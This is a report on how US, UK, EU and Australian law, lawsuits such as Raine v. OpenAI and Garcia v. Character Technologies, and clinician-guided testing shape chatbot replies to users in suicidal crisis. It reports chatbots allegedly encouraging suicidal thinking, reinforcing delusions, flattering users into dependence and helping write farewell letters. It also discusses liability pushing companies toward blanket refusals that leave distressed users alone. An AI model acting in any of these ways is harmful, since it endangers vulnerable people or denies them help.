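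| Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | Whenever a reasonable person might think it was human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours | At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours |
| Reports to the state | Annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

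Both states now require crisis referrals, adopting some of the least disputed advice in the field. IASP wants companies to fund the services they hand users off to, but neither law requires this. New York puts the penalties it collects into a suicide-prevention fund, but those penalties will raise money only if companies break the law.

California's SB 243 went further by involving a public health body. Companies must tell the Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols, and the office will publish the data. Companies must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. This requirement gives researchers a role in the law, although the law does not specify which methods qualify.

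The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret. Suppose two companies each report 50,000, but users expressed suicidal thoughts in 60,000 conversations with the first company's chatbot and 500,000 with the second's. The first company made referrals in 83% of those conversations and the second in 10%. Even the higher rate would not show whether the rest of the chatbot's reply was helpful or dangerous.

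An earlier version of the bill would have made companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide. Legislators removed that requirement, which would have given the office information about the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's. State senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill, and Megan Garcia, a bereaved mother who was suing a chatbot company, campaigned for it. Common Sense Media, the charity whose institute later tested ChatGPT's parental alerts, withdrew its support after late amendments weakened the bill.

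The first reports to California are not due until July 2027, so there are no official figures yet on whether companies comply. Until then, outsiders can read the protocols that companies publish and test whether the chatbots follow them. Californians injured because a company broke the law can also sue without waiting for a regulator, which avoids the kind of delay that frustrated families in the UK. But people usually sue only after someone has been harmed, and the plaintiff needs to know what the chatbot said.

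The European Union regulates some of the same risks through broader laws. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' mental well-being and pay for independent audits every year. Its AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. Neither law has a crisis protocol as specific as California's. Australia comes closer to regulating chatbot replies directly. Industry codes that took effect there in March 2026 require companion chatbots to protect children from suicide and self-harm content, and the country's eSafety Commissioner can enforce the codes with large fines.

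### The gap in UK law

In the UK, whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works, not on how dangerous its replies are. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content with one another. It also covers AI-generated content that a user posts on a social network. It does not cover a chatbot that only produces its own replies and gives users no way to share them.

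Two chatbots could therefore give a suicidal teenager the same harmful answer, and Ofcom could act only against the one that searched the web. Ofcom encountered this problem early in 2026, when it investigated the social network X over sexualised images created by Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI. Ofcom continued its case against X but decided against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

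The gap affects many children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship. In Ofcom's earlier research, 11% of children who used AI had turned to it for conversation or friendship.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close the gap. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on using this power, which opened on 8 December. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how to extend the law, not whether to, and propose a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom. Companies would have to assess how likely their chatbots are to produce illegal content and then reduce that risk, and would face the same maximum fines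 as platforms.

The proposal would close the legal gap but might leave much of the health problem unaddressed, because it concerns illegal content. A chatbot that agrees with a user that life is hopeless, or continues a role-play without mentioning a helpline, may do harm without producing anything illegal. The suicide offence also depends on intention, which is hard to apply to software, so the regulations will need to specify when a chatbot's reply counts as illegal content. California and New York avoid part of this difficulty by requiring a protocol whether or not the chatbot's words would be a crime.

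Enforcement will also be harder for chatbots. Samaritans could show Ofcom that the forum's mirror site was open to anyone in the UK, but a conversation with a chatbot is private and may last for hours. Ofcom would need to run test conversations, get access to companies' records, or both.

Until the consultation closes on 26 January 2027, suicide-prevention organisations can propose such tests and a duty to respond safely to users in crisis. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

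## Lawsuits and consumer-protection investigations

A bereaved family can sue a company without waiting for a regulator to act. Lawsuits can push companies to follow health advice in two ways. A company that expects to pay damages for an injury has a reason to prevent it. Each side must also hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery, and these can reveal that the company received the advice and set it aside. At one trial, for example, a lawyer questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the 18 experts who had raised concerns about cosmetic filters.

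### Negligence, warnings and Section 230

Many of these suits allege negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed its users reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused an injury as a result. A related claim, failure to warn, is that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. Expert advice is useful evidence for both claims because a company that specialists had warned about a risk cannot easily argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

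Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, blocks many lawsuits against platforms by protecting them from liability for what their users post. A parent will therefore struggle to win damages from Instagram for hosting a stranger's post about self-harm. Lawyers in California focused instead on features the companies had built, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

In October 2023 a Los Angeles court dismissed the plaintiffs' product-liability claims. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts that the court allowed them to pursue claims of negligence against all the companies and fraudulent concealment against Meta. Atkins's *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025) reports that two years later the judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial.

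This strategy got the cases to a jury, but it left out much of what suicide-prevention organisations advise on. At the first trial, the court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen, so they could hold a company responsible for an endless feed but not for the graphic images that experts had wanted Instagram to ban.

Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words. Its immunity applies to information that someone else provides, and anyone who helps create or develop information legally counts as its provider. A chatbot composes its replies, so its developer appears to be at least partly responsible for creating them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI.

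The counterargument is that a chatbot draws on patterns in other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt, much as a search engine displays extracts from other people's web pages. The comparison is reasonable when a chatbot summarises a news article, but much weaker when it writes a new reply to a distressed person after hours of conversation. If courts accept that difference, families suing AI developers will be able to ask a jury to judge the chatbot's words themselves.

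### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors decided the companies knew their design was dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and had failed to warn of it adequately. They awarded KGM $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million (70%) and YouTube's was $1.8 million (30%). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

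Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the jury as the first to treat social media apps as defective products. The plaintiff's general argument was that the apps were defective, but the court had dismissed the product-liability claims, so the verdict was based on negligence.

KGM's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. One said that to win over teenagers, the company had to "bring them in as tweens". Another found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. The documents don't mention any health advice that Meta had rejected, but they suggest that such advice had to compete with the company's growth goals.

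In early June, the judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, or $4.2 million about every 37 minutes. But KGM's case was a bellwether, a test trial meant to guide the outcome of about 2,000 similar pending cases. If each of them cost Meta $4.2 million, the total would be $8.4 billion, or about seven weeks' profit, though many will fail or settle for less. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

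The New Mexico jury reached its verdict a day before the Los Angeles jury did. The state had accused Meta of violating New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by deceiving the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as public health. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). IASP has asked technology companies to fund the services they send people to, and this order would force Meta to do something similar.

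Biedscheid also told Meta to improve its age checks, cap the hours young people spend on its platforms, and limit how its chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal and could ask to delay payment until the appeal was over, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

In October 2026 a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, more than 26 times the total in the children's case, for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors had counted nearly 44 million violations, which could have cost Meta $219 billion at $5,000 each. The children's case involved 75,000 violations. Penalties calculated this way depend on the number of violations, so they are a poor guide to how much a company harmed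 anyone's health.

### What a verdict establishes about cause

KGM's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, which in California means more than a remote or trivial one. They did not have to prove that social media was the main cause of her illness. The coroner in Molly Russell's case applied a similar test in finding that online material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Jurors in a civil case need only think a claim more likely true than false, and nine of the twelve had to agree. They consistently split ten to two on liability.

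The jury heard about one woman, and nobody can know how she would have fared without the apps. A study of whether Instagram causes depression would compare many heavy users with similar people who did not use it heavily. Meta pointed to the woman's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jury evidently thought social media could have made an existing problem worse, which is plausible. But its verdict does not estimate how many other teenagers the apps have harmed, or how badly. The verdict also concerned depression, anxiety and body image, so it is not evidence about deaths by suicide.

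The companies told jurors there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. Even if they were right about the research, a product with a small average effect can still seriously hurt a minority of its users, and jurors could not tell from the average whether KGM was one of them.

Biedscheid ruled more broadly that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm and suicide risk among young people in New Mexico. A finding about a whole state is closer to a scientific claim than a finding about one person, but the judge still had to choose between competing experts, and researchers may disagree with his choice. Trials are more informative about what a company knew, because its own documents can show that directly.

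### Settling before all the evidence is public

Meta's next major trial, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in Oakland in August 2026. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). About $5 billion of that depends on whether competitors accept similar restrictions and payments. Reports of a total of about $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

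Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and hidden "like" counts. Most of the terms must stay in place for ten years. A court-approved agreement of that length is far more likely to produce lasting change than the promises Meta made after earlier scandals.

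The agreement does less about suicide and self-harm content. Meta will "maintain our current content standards" for teenagers, try to respond faster to their reports, and regularly evaluate how often they encounter harmful material. These evaluations could supply the measurement that Fairplay's testers asked for, if Meta publishes the results. Meta also says that it already blocked teenagers from using cosmetic-surgery filters and will now block extreme makeup filters. The legally binding agreement therefore addresses, at least for teenagers, a concern that 18 experts had raised and Zuckerberg had overruled.

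An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, more access than any advisory council is known to have had. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, though the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

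The states obtained changes to the product but gave up some of the disclosure a full trial would have brought. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said "devastating evidence" had been emerging in court. Parents may well benefit more from a daily limit now than from another month of embarrassing documents. The loss is greater for researchers and for health organisations that want to know what Meta did with their advice. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits, so more documents may still come out.

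### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She accused the company of recklessly offering minors lifelike companions without proper safeguards, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. Garcia said her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that played a fictional character, and that it had failed to direct him to help when he mentioned suicide.

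Character Technologies argued mainly that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive a chatbot's words, just as it protects their right to read a novel. The argument has some force, because a ruling that treated all chatbot output as a product rather than speech could let governments censor it. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, can adapt its next sentence to what a lonely teenager has just confided.

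In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, including product-liability claims over the app's design. The Los Angeles court had refused to allow such claims over social media. Conway also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling let Garcia try to prove that the chatbot had contributed to the death, but did not decide whether it had.

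In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement left the free-speech question unresolved. Because there was no public trial, outsiders still know little about what advice Character Technologies had received before Garcia's son died.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking, given him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened. If that is right, OpenAI's system detected the risk, but the company had no adequate plan for responding to it.

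OpenAI denied responsibility. In its answer that November, it said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by evading safeguards. It also argued that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively, and it included Section 230 among its legal defences.

Both sides' numbers could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still say something dangerous in between. OpenAI's complaint about terms of use is its least convincing point, because a company that offers a product to teenagers should expect some of them to ignore its rules, especially when they are in distress.

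On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This matches a central part of the family's complaint, though OpenAI was not referring specifically to Adam's case.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, so that one judge could manage them together. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The request for coordination discussed eight of the cases. Five of these concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). These ages show that the problem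 is not limited to children, and parental controls would have done nothing for most of the five.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In April, a federal judge allowed a separate suit over another man's death to continue. He was deciding how overlapping cases should proceed, not whether OpenAI was at fault, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

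One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times over three sessions. A filter that looks for words associated with suicide might not flag a discussion of Greek ethics. The case also shows that a family abroad can sue in OpenAI's home city.

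OpenAI's liability was undecided when KQED reported on the families in December 2026. Plaintiffs are likely to request the company's internal safety evaluations during discovery, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Unless OpenAI settles first, those files could show what clinicians told it about ChatGPT's replies and when.

### Investigations under consumer-protection law

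Consumer-protection law mainly covers what a company promised. If a state can show that a company misled people about safety, it does not always have to prove that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. This makes the law a natural way to challenge a company that never put its written policy changes into practice.

Eight US states used this approach against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The states say OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while its products gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI's own council had raised the same concern about the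 planned erotic chatbot. The states' claims are allegations, and because the states had the same lawyers, the claims do not come from eight independent investigations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces similar rules nationally. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children, what they told parents, and how they made money from keeping users engaged. The FTC can issue such orders for research, without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. Its questions covered much of the information that advisory councils would need but rarely appear to receive.

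CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was investigating possible consumer-protection violations by the two developers. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The investigation is broader than suicide and self-harm, and the subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

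### Product changes during litigation

Companies have often changed their products soon after someone sued them.

| Legal action | Product change | Interval | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of US states sue Meta, 24 October 2023 | Meta announces that it will hide self-harm posts from teenagers, 9 January 2024 | 11 weeks | The UK's new Online Safety Act, the coroner's report and Meta's own advisers |
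| Garcia sues Character Technologies, 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, 29 October 2025 | About a year | More lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and California's SB 243 |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Nearly five weeks | The FTC inquiry, a Senate hearing and existing plans |
| Four states take Meta to trial, August 2026 | Meta agrees to time limits and an audit, 26 August 2026 | Less than ten days | Proposed laws in California |

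Only the last row documents a causal link, because the settlement requires the changes. In the other rows, the order of events fits several explanations. The states' lawsuit may have sped up Meta's January 2024 decision, but the company was considering something similar before the states sued.

The time between a lawsuit and a safety change can mislead in other ways. Large companies announce safety features so often that one is likely to follow any lawsuit within a few months. Meta's own list of safety features had 53 items by 2025. Some changes also take longer to build than that time allows. OpenAI probably could not have designed parental controls from scratch in under five weeks, but it could have brought the launch forward. An internal message giving the lawsuit as the reason for a change would be better evidence, and discovery sometimes produces such documents.

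A change made under legal pressure may also fail to work, as Fairplay found with Instagram's restriction and the Youth AI Safety Institute found with ChatGPT's parental alerts.

### Does liability make companies defensive?

Critics worry that these lawsuits reward companies for caution more than for care. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that life feels pointless. If the chatbot replies and the teenager later dies, a lawyer can read the reply to a jury. A refusal to discuss the subject would give the lawyer much less to read, even if it left the teenager alone with the thought. Saltz and Leibowicz warn against this outcome.

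Some evidence supports the worry that lawsuits push companies to avoid the subject of suicide. In September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. Taken literally, that would stop ChatGPT from helping a 16-year-old write a story about surviving a suicidal crisis. But Altman also said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of teenagers having suicidal thoughts, so its plan went beyond refusing to discuss the subject.

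The Raines' amended complaint shows how a lawsuit can discourage sound practice. It alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards in 2024, when it replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one telling ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation". Many clinicians would support the newer instruction in principle. The family argues that ChatGPT stayed in the conversation and then made things worse. A jury could punish OpenAI for how ChatGPT handled the conversation without objecting to the instruction to continue it, but a cautious company lawyer may still conclude that refusing is safer.

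Character.AI responded more drastically. It limited under-18s to two hours a day, lowered the limit over several weeks, and then ended open-ended chat for them in November 2025. Since the service was built around emotional attachment and the evidence that it benefited teenagers was weak, this looks more like withdrawing an unsafe product than refusing to help. Some teenagers still lost something they relied on, and the gradual reduction suggests that the company knew they would.

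The other fear is that companies will stop studying harm, because research that finds a problem becomes evidence against them. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on risks to children in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegation. Companies could also be reluctant to consult outside experts in writing, since a documented warning is most damaging if the company ignored it.

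Ignorance is not a complete defence, because negligence covers dangers that a company should have known about. The eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of releasing one model after another without enough testing. But plaintiffs will usually find it harder to prove what a company would have discovered through testing than to show a jury the company's own written records.

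## How clinicians' advice enters a chatbot, and what outside tests find

A court can make a company pay for what its chatbot said, but someone still has to work out what it should have said and change the next version accordingly. OpenAI has recruited clinicians to help with this, and in October 2025 it published figures on what they did and what changed. Outside researchers have since found that newer chatbots are much safer in an obvious crisis, though many still leave out help that clinicians consider important.

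### From a clinician's judgement to a chatbot's reply

Someone who writes that life feels pointless needs a different reply from someone who has made a plan, so developers start by defining levels of risk and describing a good reply to each. OpenAI keeps these descriptions in guides it calls taxonomies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company maps possible harms and begins measuring them before it reviews its definitions with outside experts. The experts may therefore never hear about a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence campaigns but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with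 reality*.

Clinicians also write ideal answers to sample messages and grade the chatbot's own replies. OpenAI uses the resulting tests internally, but a public test by the company Scale AI, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), shows how such grading can work. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, with notes on each. For most conversations, an AI model turned the notes into a draft checklist for a good reply, which the clinician then corrected. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Without these changes, the checklists would have contained the model's idea of good care.

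The developer then trains the model on the clinicians' answers and grades, which makes similar replies more likely. It can also use the grades to check the accuracy of a second AI system, which then scores thousands of replies that clinicians don't have time to read. The clinicians' advice can get lost during this process. The model may learn to add a helpline number, the most visible feature of the good examples, without learning when to give it. Other training may reward the model for being agreeable or brief, which can work against the advice. If the automated grader makes a mistake, it will repeat it across thousands of replies.

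Some advice goes into software that runs separately from the model. This software looks for signs of risk and can display a helpline, pass the conversation to a safer model or alert a parent. Product teams have to agree to build these features. In March 2025, after a study found worrying patterns among heavy users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety researchers considered suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected, according to the part of the Times investigation quoted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

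### What OpenAI's figures mean

By October 2025 OpenAI had a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had worked on its mental health research in the previous few months. They wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the model's replies, or gave general guidance. OpenAI did not say how many did each task, so the total does not distinguish someone who commented once on a draft from someone who graded hundreds of replies.

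OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated that this would be 1.35 million people, based on the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026. If the share has stayed the same, it would be 1.5 million at the 1 billion users the company claimed by September 2026. Many of the same people may be counted in more than one week, so multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

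Signs this rare are hard to detect accurately. If OpenAI's software caught 90% of the 1.35 million people and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other users, it would find about 1.2 million people at risk and raise nearly 900,000 false alarms. More than four in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

The company measured its improvement on suicide and self-harm in three ways.

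| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | 65% fewer replies fell short of OpenAI's guides than in mid-August 2025 |
| Clinicians' grades on a sample of 630 | 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model |
| Automated grades on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% of replies complied with the guides, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 3 October as the deployment date of the update that the 65% figure describes. OpenAI did not publish the share of poor replies before the update, so the 65% figure alone does not show how many remain. A 65% reduction would lower a starting share of 20% to 7%, and a starting share of 2% to 0.7%. If 1.35 million people each received one reply a week, that would leave 94,500 poor replies a week in the first case and 9,450 in the second.

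The automated grades are easier to interpret. Failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, on conversations chosen for their difficulty. All three results show improvement, which is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the guides and published the scores.

Clinicians who graded the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether it was desirable. Suppose two clinicians grade 100 of a model's replies. They both approve 60, both reject 14, and disagree about the other 26, so they agree 74% of the time. The model scores 60% if a reply needs both clinicians' approval and 86% if it needs only one. With a pass mark of 80%, the same replies would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. A developer that publishes a score based on such judgements should also publish how it settles disagreements.

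Clinicians agree more readily on narrower questions. In Scale AI's test, three clinicians separately judged whether a reply met each item on the checklist. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When they judged whether each reply as a whole was safe and fit to send, their agreement was about 0.03. A developer can therefore check advice such as "ask whether the user is safe now" more easily than advice such as "respond with care", though a reply can meet every item on a checklist and still sound cold.

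### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

In its February 2026 update, OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May it introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They address a weakness, because a request that looks harmless on its own may mean something else in light of an earlier chat.

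OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) is unusually specific about the clinicians' role. Members of the Global Physician Network, including specialists in suicide prevention, advised on when ChatGPT should create a summary, how much earlier context might matter, and for how long. The document does not say what they recommended or whether OpenAI rejected any of their advice.

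OpenAI reported that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread across several chats. Again it did not give the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%, but the first would leave four times as many unsafe replies. In its tests the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so at least some of them probably contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal in later chats.

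OpenAI can meet its one-hour target for reviewing Trusted Contact alerts only if it has enough staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, however, describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Even if only 1% of 1.35 million people needed a review each week, at ten minutes per review, OpenAI would need 56 full-time reviewers who did nothing else. Clinicians' rules on when to alert someone, however good, will not help a user whose case is still waiting for review.

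OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might tell law enforcement about an imminent threat to other people but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. This avoids the forced hospital visits that critics of Facebook's system objected to. It also leaves an adult who has not named a trusted contact with only ChatGPT's reply and whatever helpline it displays, so the quality of the reply matters even more.

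AI developers can lose expertise when staff leave. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher who reportedly helped shape how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, was due to leave at the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Her successors would have the written guides but might not know the reasons for everything in them.

### What other developers disclose

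Anthropic, which makes Claude, told a reporter that it had invested in "expert-informed training" and in software that recognises signs of a crisis and shows sources of support. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director at Google, said the company was applying to its AI tools the same "research-backed approach" it had long used to help people find crisis support. Both statements appear in Axios' *Study* (2026). They suggest arrangements similar to OpenAI's, but are too short to show what any expert recommended.

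Meta's public statement about expert review of its AI protections is no more specific. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s removed the riskiest conversations for teenagers who give their real age, but did nothing for adults.

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published a large test of how chatbots reply to users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. They and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access so that it could compare their consumer apps with the versions they sell to software developers. Transluce also tested Meta's models but did not list Meta among the companies that had helped.

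Neither Transluce nor Scale AI listed Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, among the developers whose models they tested. California and New York wrote their crisis-protocol laws for companion chatbots, so the largest tests omit a service of the kind that worried legislators most.

### Newer models are safer in an obvious crisis

Companies have since replaced many of the models tested in 2025, so those results are mostly of historical interest. In March of that year, RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reported that two of three leading models judged other people's replies to suicidal statements about as well as mental health professionals did. The researchers did not test the models' own replies. Others did, and found worse results. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* concluded that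 none of the models it compared met basic clinical standards for high-risk situations.

Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025. The chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but still failed to recognise other conditions that affect teenagers. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026), a roundup of published tests, includes one in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. The roundup appears on the website of an app company, which may benefit from doubts about its competitors.

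Transluce tested 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, using software that played 157 different users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each of the more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association, helped to define and validate the behaviours. Seven of the behaviours had a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other seven were more exploratory.

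The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they connected users with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

This is good outside evidence for OpenAI's claim that its replies have improved. It cannot show that clinicians caused the improvement, because lawsuits, regulators and general progress in AI were also pushing toward better replies. Transluce could also access the older models only through the versions for software developers, so people who used them in an app may have had additional protection.

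That protection may have been limited, since Transluce found that current apps were not generally safer than the developer versions, apart from their helpline banners. If so, most of the clinicians' influence has to come through the model's training, and a banner cannot make up for a poor reply.

The remaining failures often begin with a practical request. Many models will still help write a farewell letter, or a story about suicide when the details suggest it is about the user. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are poor at detecting distress in such requests. Some replies urge the user to seek support and then provide what the user asked for. A test that checks only for helpline numbers would count those replies as successes.

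In a peer-reviewed study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared how several models handled crises. They concluded that reliability depended heavily on the developer's safety work, not only on the model's size or whether it was open to the public. This suggests that larger models won't necessarily handle crises more reliably, which is a reason for clinicians to keep giving advice as models become more capable.

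### Recognising a crisis but leaving out help

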